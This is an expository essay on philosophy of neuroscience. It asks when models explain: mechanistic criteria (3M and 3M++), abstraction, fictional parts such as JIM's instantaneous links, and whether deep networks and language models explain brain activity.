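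We could add the true detail that the first cell has 10,000 open sodium channels, each with a conductance of 20 picosiemens, for a total of 200,000 picosiemens. With 20,000 open channels of 10 picosiemens each, the total would be the same and so would the peak. The number of channels therefore doesn't improve our explanation of the difference in voltage, but it would matter if we were asking why the current fluctuates so little.

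The number of channels does affect the peak, which would fall if a poison blocked half of them. But once we know the total conductance, the number makes no further difference. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. It is a better reason to omit a detail than convenience, and it would apply even to someone with unlimited computing power.

### Problems with contrasts

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accepted the general idea in 2021 but thought it needed revision. One problem is that it gives a single event in one cell indefinitely many mechanisms. An impulse peaks at 30 mV rather than 40, at 30 rather than 20, and now rather than a second later, and each contrast would be a separate phenomenon with its own mechanism. It is also odd to treat "30 rather than 40" as something in the world that a mechanism could produce. Kohár and Krickel prefer to say that there is one mechanism and that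 the contrasts belong to our descriptions of it.

They also objected that mechanists had no test of relevance to a contrast. Mutual manipulability picks out the components of a mechanism, but not all of these help explain why the impulse peaked at 30 mV rather than higher. Krickel and colleagues set out the test that Kohár and Krickel proposed instead:

1. Identify the mechanism of the actual impulse.
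2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Find the one among these that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two that all the other higher-peak mechanisms share.

The last step is meant to exclude peculiarities of one alternative, but it can exclude too much. An impulse could peak higher because the ratio of conductances is greater or because there is more sodium outside the cell. Neither difference is common to all the alternatives. They do all share a higher value for the whole expression in the formula, but that value is the peak voltage itself, which we were trying to explain. The test works better when the contrast is narrow, as with two particular neurons that have the same balance points.

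Mechanists must also decide how far down an explanation should go. Kohár and Krickel suggest stopping at "crucial points of intervention", where one can produce the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping point may depend on practical matters such as the tools available. If so, a new drug or electrode could make an old explanation incomplete, which is awkward for mechanists who want completeness to be objective.

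### Abstraction within mechanistic explanation

Other mechanists argued that their view had never needed maximal detail. In a 2013 paper, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel maintained that biologists often explain something by describing only how the parts of a mechanism are connected. A common pattern in gene networks is the *feedforward loop*. Protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and the cell makes protein Z only when X and Y are both present. Suppose Y builds up towards its maximum with a time constant of 10 minutes, and Z needs half the maximum. The cell starts to make Z after

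*10 × ln 2 ≈ 7 minutes*

A 5-minute burst of X therefore produces no Z, but a 20-minute burst does. This explains how the cell ignores brief signals, and the same explanation applies to any three proteins connected in this way with these timings. The model leaves out almost everything about the proteins, but it meets both clauses of 3M because each variable stands for a real component and each dependency stands for a causal relation.

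Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation of a general phenomenon has to be abstract. An explanation of how neurons in general fire can't include a type of channel that only some of them have. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, likewise argues that explanatory models should contain only causally relevant detail. He applies this to Blue Brain, a project to simulate columns of the cortex in great biological detail, and to Chris Eliasmith's Spaun, a simulated brain that can perform eight tasks.

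Krickel and colleagues extend the point to networks. In a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease, Yu and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from the brain and measured how closely the activity of 90 regions was synchronised in each of five frequency bands. The hubs, which are the best-connected regions in healthy people, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients whose hubs were less well connected had poorer cognitive scores. More severe hub damage may therefore explain why some patients have cognitive deficits and others don't. Listing every connection in every patient's brain wouldn't improve this explanation, because the lists would differ from patient to patient. As Krickel and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is only correlational, so we don't yet know that damage to the hubs causes the deficits.

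### Which counterexamples survive?

All of them count against the claim that adding true detail always improves an explanation. They count less against 3M, and how much depends on the question each model is used to answer.

If someone asks how a second bar weakens a V1 cell's response, the normalisation equation is a sketch, and finding the circuit responsible would improve it. This is true even though other brain areas use other circuits, just as gears matter to how a clockwork watch keeps time even though quartz watches exist. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the inference that because a computation has many realisations, it provides a separate kind of explanation. Wajnerman Paz (2017) takes a middle position, arguing that canonical computations support a form of pluralism but are compatible with some of mechanists' general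 claims about explanation.

Efficient coding can explain why so many brain areas normalise and why simple cells have Gabor-like fields, provided there is evidence that efficiency played a part. Egan's explanations also hold as accounts of why a computation suits its task. These cases refute the claim that every explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, but they don't refute 3M when it is limited to explanations of *how* a system does something.

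Ross's example is the hardest to classify. Class I neurons can fire very slowly and Class II neurons can't because they pass from rest to firing in different ways. Craver and Kaplan could accept this difference as an abstract fact about the organisation of each cell. But Ross wants to know why cells with such different channels behave alike, and part of the answer is a theorem. No experimenter could intervene on the theorem to see what would happen if it were false. Brun, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compares several accounts of computational explanation, including Ross's and Chirimuuta's, and concludes that many of them, but not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations. Ross's case seems to belong partly to each group, since experiments show that a cell belongs to Class I, while mathematics shows why its particular channels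 then make so little difference near the threshold.

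## Can a model with fictional parts explain?

A model that leaves out parts of a mechanism can still be true of the rest, but adding a part the real system lacks makes the model false. Such a part counts against the model under the 3M criteria. Yet scientists sometimes add these parts knowingly, and several philosophers think the resulting models explain.

### A recognition model with impossible links

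Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists explain mental abilities with models whose elements often match no distinct part of the brain. He describes three ways of building them:

- *Reification* treats something as an object when no such object exists. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of how people understand sentences has a limited stock of "activation". In the brain, this corresponds to a mixture of transmitter function, metabolic support and wiring.
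- *Functional abstraction* divides a system by what its parts do, even if the divisions cut across its anatomy.
- *Fictionalisation* adds a part that the modellers know doesn't exist, because the model needs it to work.

Weiskopf's example of fictionalisation is JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), a neural network that John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. JIM recognises objects in line drawings by breaking them into simple solid shapes called *geons*, such as blocks, cones and cylinders. It has seven layers. The early ones find edges, corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions. The middle ones work out the shape of each geon and where it lies relative to the others, and the last ones combine this information to identify the object. (Hummel and Biederman hadn't solved the problem of finding axes of symmetry, so they entered the axes by hand.)

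A mug and a bucket can consist of the same two geons, a cylinder and a curved handle, so the relations between geons matter. The mug's handle is at the side and the bucket's is on top. If the cells for "cylinder", "handle", "above" and "below" are all active at once, their activity doesn't show which geon is above the other. JIM solves this by making the cells for a geon and its relations fire at the same times. Suppose the handle's cells fire at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds and the cylinder's at 10, 30 and 50. If the cell for "above" fires at 0, 20 and 40, "above" applies to the handle.

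Hummel and Biederman joined the cells in each group by "fast enabling links" to keep them synchronized. These links are separate from the connections that carry excitation and inhibition, and signals cross a chain of them instantly, however long the chain is. Hummel and Biederman admitted that this was "clearly incorrect", but added that the task didn't need such a strong assumption.

In the example, if a signal crosses ten links and each takes 0.1 milliseconds, the last cell fires 1 millisecond late and still clearly belongs to its own group. If each link takes 1 millisecond, the last cell fires 10 milliseconds late, at the same time as the cells for another geon. So infinite speed is a safe assumption only if the real delays are short compared with the gaps between groups.

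JIM behaved like people in several tests. Moving, resizing or mirror-reversing a picture made little difference to either, while rotating it on the page made both perform worse. Weiskopf is certain that the brain has no fibres that serve only to synchronise cells. But distant brain regions do sometimes fire in synchrony, and he thinks modellers lose nothing of interest by representing this with links.

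His defence covers the links better than their function, which is to produce synchrony. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain uses synchrony to keep track of which features belong together. If it doesn't, JIM is wrong about how people recognise a bucket, despite its success with rotated pictures.

### Paths that no electron follows

Bokulich defends explanatory fictions with examples from physics. In a 2012 paper, she counted the paths of electrons in quantum dots as explanatory, but not Ptolemy's epicycles.

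A *quantum dot* is a tiny region of semiconductor that confines electrons. Physicists often explain how well a dot conducts electricity by tracing the paths electrons would take if they bounced around inside it like billiard balls. According to quantum mechanics, electrons have no definite paths. But suppose one of these imaginary paths returns to its starting point and encloses an area *A*. In a weak magnetic field, it contributes a ripple to the dot's conductance that repeats each time the field increases by

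*ΔB = h / (eA)*

where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the charge of an electron. In a square dot 1 micrometre wide, a diamond-shaped path that touches the middle of each wall encloses half a square micrometre, so the ripple repeats about every 8 millitesla. In a dot half as wide, the path encloses a quarter of the area and the ripple repeats about every 33.

Bokulich's test for such explanations has three conditions:

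1. The explanation refers to a model, which may be idealised or fictional.
2. The model captures how the phenomenon depends on other things, so people can use it to answer a wide range of what-if questions.
3. A *justificatory step* shows where the model applies and how far to trust it.

The electron paths pass because physicists can use them to work out what would happen in a dot of another size or shape, and can also derive the rules for using them as an approximation to quantum mechanics. The approximation works when the electron's wavelength (typically about 0.05 micrometres) is much smaller than the dot.

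Epicycles are a less simple case than they look, because modern astronomers can justify them too. The position of Mars as seen from the Earth is

*Mars from Earth = Mars from Sun − Earth from Sun*

Both terms on the right trace near-circles, so two circles can reproduce the result. No object moves on Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars, but he made its radius 0.66 times that of the deferent, which is also the ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's.

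Ptolemy's epicycles can't answer the what-if questions. If the Earth's orbit were 10 per cent larger, the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would all have to grow by 10 per cent relative to their deferents. Ptolemy's model treats these sizes as unrelated, so nobody could work this out from it. An astronomer could add a rule linking all three to the size of the Earth's orbit, but would then be explaining the planets' reversals by the Earth's motion, as Copernicus did.

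Bokulich's what-if condition may accept cases that aren't explanations. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can work out the pole's height from the shadow, and a different shadow would imply a different pole, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Woodward can exclude this case because nobody can change the pole by intervening on the shadow. Bokulich drops his intervention requirement to allow non-causal explanations. Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson, and later Samuel Schindler, objected that she then can't exclude the shadow. She replies that every account of non-causal explanation faces this problem, and that her 2012 paper outlines a solution. The objection doesn't apply to the quantum dot, since experimenters can change its shape or the magnetic field and watch the conductance change.

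### Are explanations things in the world?

Mechanists resist fictions partly because of what they think explanations are. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) distinguishes several uses of "explain". A teacher explains the nerve impulse to a class, a set of equations explains it on paper, and a flow of ions explains it whether or not anyone knows. Craver gives priority to the last use, so some phenomena can have explanations that nobody will ever find. On this *ontic view*, explanations are facts in the world, and models are good when they convey information about those facts.

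Craver imagines a teacher who tells students that nerve impulses come from black holes in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell. The students may feel that they understand, but they have not learned an explanation, because there are no black holes there.

He accepts some falsehoods in models. Treating a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder, for example, can bring out facts about it that a more accurate model would obscure. In his view, such a model conveys true information about the explanation without being a true representation of it. He says that theories of reference, not theories of explanation, should account for how a false model can do this. But assigning the problem to theories of reference doesn't solve it, since we still need to know which false models convey the information.

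Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that the ontic view is incoherent. Craver says that explanations in the world are neither good nor bad, but he also wants a theory of explanation to separate good explanations from bad ones. He counts explanation as a scientific achievement, and a flow of ions isn't an achievement. Bokulich also borrows Cory Wright's argument that "cause" and "explain" can't mean the same thing, because loud noise *caused* a musician's hearing loss at a particular time in the past but *explains* it now as much as it did then.

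A mechanist could give up this use of the word and keep the 3M criteria, which are about models anyway. Bokulich therefore also attacks the weaker claim that a model explains only if it accurately represents the causes. Her example is the tides. The Moon pulls more strongly on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and the difference raises two bulges in the oceans. The strength of this effect is proportional to *M/d³*, where *M* is the mass of the body that causes it and *d* is its distance. The Sun is about 27 million times as massive as the Moon and 390 times as far away, so its effect relative to the Moon's is

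*27,000,000 / 390³ ≈ 0.46*

Tides vary in size over the month because the Sun's and Moon's effects combine differently. At new and full moon they add up to 1.46 times the Moon's effect alone, and at half moon they partly cancel, leaving 0.54 times.

According to general relativity, however, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, not a force. Oceanographers know this but still use a gravitational force to explain the tides. Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* and found no article on tides that mentioned general relativity. She calls the force a *credentialed fiction* because physicists have compared it with the more accurate theory and established when it is safe to use. She thinks an explanation in terms of curved spacetime would be worse because it would hide how the tides depend on the Moon, the coastline and the depth of the sea.

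She is right that oceanographers don't need general relativity, but her example is less fictional than it seems. Tides arise because the pull of gravity varies from place to place. A uniform pull would move the Earth and its oceans together and raise no tide. In general relativity, this variation appears as the curvature of spacetime, so the quantity that explains the tides has a real counterpart even if the force doesn't. Jessica Wilson goes further and argues that Newtonian forces are real, though not fundamental.

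### What does the false part contribute?

Michael Strevens holds that the false parts of a model don't explain the phenomenon. He divides an idealised model into the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and the false assumptions, which mark what makes no difference. On this account, the assumption that JIM's links are infinitely fast indicates that the exact delay doesn't matter.

Belot and Jansson say something similar about electron paths. Physicists can start from quantum mechanics and prove theorems about approximate solutions. These theorems contain the mathematics of classical paths, so nobody has to add an imaginary electron that follows them. Bokulich replies that physicists gain insight by interpreting the mathematics as paths. They probably do, but a false account can also give people a vivid sense of how something works.

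Mechanists can better reply that the paths stand in for something real, even though the ball is fictional. An electron in a dot behaves as a wave, and the wave can be concentrated along one of the billiard-ball paths, a pattern physicists call a *scar*. Parts of the wave that travel round the path reinforce or cancel one another depending on the magnetic field.

Povich (2017) brings the two sides closer together in *Model and World* by proposing that a model explains when it provides approximately true information about the things in the world that the phenomenon depends on. He considers 3M's mapping requirement too strict, because one can convey information about a mechanism without representing any of its parts, for instance by describing what the mechanism is not like. Electron paths would meet his condition, since they show how conductance depends on the walls of the dot. The flagpole's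 shadow would not, because the pole's height doesn't depend on the shadow.

### Are psychological models unfinished?

Mechanists have another reply for psychology. A *functional analysis* explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, it might explain a child's ability to do long division by the child's abilities to multiply, subtract and copy numbers. In 2011, Piccinini and Craver argued that functional analyses are mechanism sketches that leave out structural details. Their main reason, according to Povich, is that functions and structures constrain each other. If people store beliefs separately from desires, for instance, the brain must have some way to distinguish the two. A functional analysis therefore contains some information about the mechanism, and neuroscientists can supply the rest.

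Weiskopf replies in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* that one can add two kinds of detail to an explanation. A psychologist who has proposed a memory store can say more about what it holds and in what form, or a neuroscientist can say which cells it consists of. Weiskopf thinks only the psychologist's kind is needed to complete the original explanation. If every part needed a further explanation at a lower level, neuroscientists' own explanations would also be sketches until they reached basic physics.

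His main example is Alan Baddeley's *phonological loop*, a short-lived store for speech sounds that people refresh by silently repeating its contents. People find it harder to recall "man, cat, map, cab, can" in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", because similar sounds in the store are easy to confuse. But if they read the words while repeating an unrelated word, the similar-sounding list is no longer harder. In Baddeley's model, people use the same silent speech to turn print into sound, and repeating the unrelated word prevents them from doing this. We can work this out without knowing where in the brain the loop is.

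In *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, Stinson (2013) also denies that cognitive models are sketches, partly because of how researchers develop them. She compares neurobiologists' models of how sodium channels filter ions with psychologists' models of how attention filters information. In her account, psychologists refined the same kind of information-processing model they had started with, rather than filling in missing parts and activities.

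These are good reasons to let psychologists explain at their own level, but they support abstraction, not fiction. If people have a store of speech sounds, Baddeley's model describes something real, even if it includes little about neurons.

The same is true of the "attentional gates" in John Kruschke's 1992 model of how people sort things into categories, which Weiskopf counts as a case of functional abstraction. In a simplified version, people compare a new fruit with those they remember. The similarity between two fruits is *e^(−d)*, with

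*d = a × (difference in colour) + (1 − a) × (difference in size)*

The gate sets *a*, the share of attention that goes to colour. Suppose a new fruit has the same colour as a remembered lemon but differs from it by 3 units in size. It differs from a remembered lime by 2 units in colour and 1 in size. With *a* = 0.5, *d* is 1.5 for both, so the model is equally likely to call the fruit a lemon or a lime. With *a* = 0.9, the fruit's similarity is 0.74 to the lemon and 0.15 to the lime, and the chance of "lemon" rises to 83 per cent.

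Weiskopf doubts that the brain has any particular place where attention does this. But he argues that the gates pass Craver's tests for real parts. They have stable properties, their effects can be detected in several ways, researchers can shift the gates by rewarding correct answers, and the gates operate in healthy people. Weiskopf thinks the parts of a mechanism should have fairly definite locations, and that "mechanism" hardly means anything if processes spread across the cortex count as parts. He therefore concludes that the tests apply to all good explanations, not only mechanistic ones.

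In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich accepts parts that have no specific location. His definition of a mechanism still excludes some systems, such as a solution whose concentration stays the same when its particles are rearranged. The 3M criteria support his acceptance of these parts, since they allow variables to stand for activities and organisational features as well as components. An attentional gate could meet the criteria without having a specific location in the brain.

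JIM's links are different. Weiskopf himself says that nothing in the brain corresponds to them. Cameron Buckner concedes that models with fictional parts can't be mechanism sketches, but argues that they answer fewer what-if questions because of those parts. For example, multiple sclerosis slows the signals in nerve fibres, and a model whose links carry signals instantly can't show how this might affect a patient's ability to recognise objects.

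### Idealisation, placeholder or empty posit

To judge a false element in a model, we can ask whether anything in the real system does its job, and then what would change if somebody corrected it. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation *harmless* if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted effect. That suggests the following distinction:

| | Does anything real do its job? | What happens if somebody corrects it? | Example |
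|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless idealisation** | Yes, but the model misdescribes it | The answers hardly change | A nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder |
| **Placeholder** | Yes, but the model doesn't show how | People can answer new questions | JIM's links, if the brain uses synchrony as JIM does |
| **Empty posit** | No | The explanation that relied on it fails | Black holes in a neuron |

How an element is classified depends on the phenomenon being explained. The infinite speed of JIM's links may be harmless in explaining how healthy people tell a mug from a bucket, but not in explaining what happens when disease slows the signals. It can also take years to find out which kind of element a model contains. Hodgkin and Huxley's activating particles might have corresponded to nothing real, but researchers later found that ion channels have charged parts with much the same function.

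A placeholder can be permanent. It differs from an empty posit because something real fills its role, whether or not anyone plans to remove it. Bokulich would object to calling electron paths placeholders if that implies that physicists should replace them, since physicists already have the more accurate theory and often prefer the paths. Hummel and Biederman likewise expected to keep their links in later versions of JIM.

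Robert Batterman raises a harder problem with harmless idealisations. When a drop falls from a tap, the neck of water above it narrows and breaks, and its shape at that moment is the same for taps of different widths and for different liquids. Physicists explain this by treating the liquid as continuous, so that the neck shrinks to zero width. Real liquids consist of molecules, and Batterman argues that a molecular model would lose the explanation because it has no point of zero width. A mechanist can answer that a neck 1 millimetre wide must become about a million times narrower before it is only a few molecules across, and that over most of this range the liquid behaves as if it were continuous. This answer shows why the false assumption gives the right shape, but not how to derive the shape without that assumption.

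## Can an artificial neural network explain a brain?

An artificial neural network misdescribes the brain in many ways. Its units pass on numbers, whereas neurons send electrical pulses, and engineers train it by a method that many researchers consider biologically implausible. These differences could be harmless idealisations, like treating a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder, or they could mean that the network works in an entirely different way. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some networks are mechanistic models of part of the brain. Their test for which networks qualify is *3M++*, a revision of Kaplan and Craver's 3M criteria.

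Their main example is the *ventral visual pathway*, the brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Signals pass from V1, where many cells respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the neurons' activity is a good indicator of what an object is. A *deep convolutional network* has a similar layout. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. A layer applies the same sets of weights at every position in the picture, much as V1 has cells for the various edge angles at each place in the visual field. Engineers adjust the weights until the last layer's output identifies the objects in photographs, typically from the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection.

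### The two demands of 3M++

Cao and Yamins first require a *predictively adequate runnable abstraction*. The model may leave out detail, but it must take the same kind of input as the real system and produce the behaviour in question, even for new inputs. A diagram with one unit per brain area fails this requirement because it would reduce each picture to a single level of activity in V1, so it couldn't distinguish two pictures that excited V1 equally. The requirement also excludes models that are given the right answer as input, such as a list of the objects in each picture, because a monkey has to work from the light that reaches its eyes.

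The second demand is *transform similarity*. No two monkeys have the same set of neurons, so comparing their brains requires a rule for translating one brain's activity into the other's. Cao and Yamins require the same kind of rule between the model and a monkey, and it should be the strictest kind that works between animals.

This excludes a huge network with a single layer between input and output. According to a well-known theorem, such a network can approximate anything a deep network computes if it has enough units, so it might recognise objects well. But it may need exponentially more units than the deep network, and it has no series of stages to match V1, V4 and IT. The rule for translating its activity into a monkey's would also be very different from the one that works between monkeys.

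A deep network can also fail to explain a system whose parts don't correspond to the network's layers. Researchers have trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input-output behavior of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network is accurate, but Cao and Yamins say it doesn't meet 3M++ because the cell doesn't contain seven subsystems connected in series.

### One neuron from two units

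For areas such as V4 and IT, researchers usually translate with a *linear mapping*:

*n(x) ≈ a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_M u_M(x)*

Here *n(x)* is one neuron's firing rate when the animal sees picture *x*, and the *u*'s are the activities of the *M* units in one layer of the network. The weights *a* stay the same for every picture. To compare two animals, one replaces the units with the other animal's neurons.

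Suppose a layer has two units and we record from one neuron:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Car | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Pear | 2 | 2 | ? |

The first two rows give *a₁* + 2*a₂* = 8 and 3*a₁* + *a₂* = 9, so *a₁* is 2 and *a₂* is 3. The mapping then predicts a firing rate of 10 for the pear. Only the pear tests the model, because two adjustable weights can fit almost any two numbers. Real layers can have thousands of units, so researchers penalise large weights and score the mapping on pictures they didn't use to fit it.

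A linear mapping can't supply a missing stage of processing. Suppose two V4 neurons each signal a different feature, and an IT neuron fires at a rate of 1 when exactly one of the features is present. Each weight then has to be 1, so the mapping predicts a rate of 2 when both features are present, but the IT neuron is silent. In line with this, a linear mapping relates V4 activity in two monkeys much better than it relates V4 and IT activity in the same monkey.

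Cao and Yamins treat the linear mapping as a provisional choice, and recent measurements suggest that it isn't quite right. In *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Kar and DiCarlo (2025) compared neural responses in eight monkeys shown the same 640 pictures. Some neurons had near-duplicates in other monkeys, but linear mappings from one monkey to another explained only about 60 per cent of the variance in a neuron's responses across pictures, even after allowing for the limited number of neurons recorded.

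Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, found a possible reason by comparing copies of one network trained from different random starting points. The copies were close to linearly related before each layer's nonlinear function and less so after it. Suppose that function is *eˣ* and a unit's input in one copy is always double the input in another. Inputs of 0, 1 and 2 in the first copy become outputs of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, while the matching inputs of 0, 2 and 4 in the second become 1, 7.4 and 54.6. No fixed weight turns the first set of outputs into the second, but taking logarithms of both restores the doubling. Thobani and colleagues therefore tried a mapping that undoes the function, fits the weights and reapplies the function. This worked better than a linear mapping for the copies and, in an approximate form, for recordings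 from 31 mice. It had no advantage for human brain scans, perhaps because they are too coarse.

### The ceiling

It would be unreasonable to ask a model to predict a monkey's brain better than another monkey's brain can. Cao and Yamins therefore take prediction between animals as the ceiling. They report a correlation of about 0.7 between network predictions and IT responses, and about 0.8 between animals. Dividing gives

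*0.7 / 0.8 ≈ 0.88*

and squaring this gives about 77 per cent of the variance that a model could be expected to explain. (They print 0.93 and 87 per cent, which would require a ceiling nearer 0.75.)

Many studies use a different ceiling, based on how consistently a neuron responds to repeated showings of the same picture. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, compares 162 networks with two monkeys and reports median ceilings of this kind of 0.71 and 0.83. A network can fall short of such a ceiling and still predict a monkey's neural responses as well as another monkey's responses do.

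Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want researchers to report the animal-to-animal figure routinely. A model passes their test if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from one another, in both behaviour and internal activity. They estimate that current models reach about 90 per cent of the ceiling on common IT recordings and in mouse visual cortex, but far less in a frontal area of the monkey brain. To pass, a model must show no significant difference in a statistical test, which is easy when there are few animals. Three monkeys give only three brain-to-brain comparisons and three model-to-brain comparisons. Even if the model did worse than every pair of brains, a standard rank test would give a two-sided *p* of 0.1, which is not significant. Feather and colleagues also require that the model's distances not be systematically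 larger, which helps, but a ceiling based on three pairs is still unreliable.

### Evidence from the visual pathway

Convolutional networks do surprisingly well on the second demand, given that engineers train them on labelled photographs rather than neural data. Late layers predict about half of the variance in IT, middle layers best predict V4, and early layers best match V1. Training also produces edge filters in the early layers that are much like the Gabor functions that describe simple cells. The networks predict IT better than models that have perfect information about the objects in each picture, so their success doesn't come only from getting the category right. They also make many of the same mistakes as people and monkeys. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) adds some evidence from intervention, reporting that electrical stimulation guided by models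 changed what the animals did.

Cao and Yamins conclude that these networks meet 3M++ in kind, though not yet with full accuracy. One shortfall concerns timing. Most of these networks send signals only forwards, whereas the brain also has connections that run backwards and within each area. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found that the networks' top layers explained about 50 per cent of the variance at the start of the IT response but less than 20 per cent between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. For many difficult pictures, IT activity identified the object only in this later period. So a forward-only network may model the first sweep of activity fairly well but later activity poorly.

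For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this trend has reversed. The match with IT peaked in networks with about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and was weaker in more accurate ones. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of pictures that helped them recognise things, and found that the most accurate networks increasingly relied on other parts, such as backgrounds. When they trained networks to use the parts people use, the match with IT improved. Meeting the first demand, at least as ImageNet measures it, therefore does not guarantee meeting the second.

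### Two clocks

Critics object that a good match with the brain may be misleading. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) uses Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin's example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although the two work quite differently.

Looking inside the clocks wouldn't necessarily show how they differ. The angle of the mechanical clock's second hand is 6 degrees times the number in the digital clock's seconds counter, so a linear mapping between them is perfect. Finding the difference requires interfering with the clocks. Jamming the wheel that drives the minute hand also stops the gears connected to it, but freezing the digital minutes counter leaves the seconds counter running. Clause (b) of the original 3M criteria, which requires the model's dependencies to match causal relations,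 would therefore exclude the digital clock as a model of the mechanical one. A linear mapping fitted to responses tests that clause only indirectly.

Bowers and colleagues also give more realistic cases. Networks readily learn shortcuts, and will classify photographs by a single stray pixel if its position predicts the category. Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs with added patches whose positions indicated the category. They then compared the network with monkey IT, using a method that measures whether two systems represent the same pictures as similar. When they put the patches for categories with similar IT activity in nearby positions, the network matched IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. They had to use the IT data to choose the positions, so the result shows that a shortcut can produce a good match, but not that it usually does.

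In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) found that language models can match monkey brain responses well without being engineered to do so. They gave the models written captions of 1,000 photographs and used the models' internal activity to predict the responses of monkeys that had seen the photographs. In IT, the language models' average score was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for networks that processed the pictures. In V1, where they had data from only one monkey, the scores were 0.11 and 0.34. Monkeys don't read captions, but Conwell and colleagues suggest that the language models can still predict their responses because the way people describe the world reflects regularities in how it looks.

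3M++ handles this case well, because a model that needs a caption doesn't take the same kind of input as the monkey and so fails the first requirement. The network with the telltale patches also fails it when shown a photograph without them. But detecting such failures requires the right new inputs, and Bowers and colleagues complain that the usual benchmarks average over large sets of pictures without testing which features matter. In controlled experiments, people who see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin call it a cat, while many networks classify it by its texture. At the time, the IT part of Brain-Score, the best-known benchmark, used data from only three monkeys and two very similar sets of images.

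Bowers and colleagues add that benchmarks exclude psychological models that can't process photographs. One is JIM, the model with impossibly fast links, whose co-designer John Hummel is among the critics. JIM would also fail the first requirement of 3M++, because its makers entered part of its input by hand. That seems harsh if the model is meant to explain how people put the parts of an object together, which happens after the stage JIM's makers skipped. The input a model has to accept should depend on the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

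Defenders of networks have answered some of these criticisms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that networks give psychologists a general framework for studying human cognition broadly without neglecting individual findings. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argue that networks predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) largely through how they process backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model of it should too.

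### Mapping the brain onto the network

The linear equation tests whether each neuron has a counterpart among the network's units. Clause (a) of 3M requires the reverse, that the model's variables have counterparts in the brain, so passing the test doesn't show that the network's components are real rather than fictional. If the network in the dog and car example had a third unit that responded only to watermarks, the mapping would give that unit a weight of zero and predict the neuron as well as before. The same would be true for any number of such units.

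Cao and Yamins say that the translation between a model and an animal should work in both directions, but most studies have tested only whether the model's units predict the animal's neurons. Muzellec and Kar (*Reverse Predictivity*, 2025) used IT neurons to predict the units instead. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained many units that the neurons couldn't predict. Mappings between monkeys worked equally well in both directions, which makes it less likely that the researchers had just failed to record the right neurons, although any such recording covers a tiny sample of IT.

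Testing predictions in both directions can also separate models that otherwise look equally good. Thobani and colleagues examined networks trained to keep units with similar responses close together, as neurons are in visual cortex. These networks predicted human brain scans about as well as ordinary ones did. When the researchers predicted the networks from the scans instead, the results were clearly better for networks with a moderate degree of spatial organisation.

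In August 2026, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that training can reduce the mismatch. They pushed one layer of a network to concentrate its activity in fewer independent patterns, and the share of its variance that IT neurons could predict rose from 12 to 29 per cent. They describe the loss in the usual direction as modest. However, their combined score is

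*2FR / (F + R)*

where *F* is the variance the network explains in the neurons and *R* the variance the neurons explain in the network. The score reached 31 per cent, and with *R* at 29 that implies an *F* of only about 33. A simpler layer is easier to predict from almost anything, so some of the gain may come from removing patterns the brain lacks without adding any that it has.

### Do language models show how people process language?

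Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply 3M++ to large language models. They conclude that these models can give how-possibly explanations of how people acquire and use language, but don't yet meet the conditions for how-actually ones. They disagree both with linguists who dismiss the models as irrelevant to human language and with those who think the models make traditional theories of grammar unnecessary.

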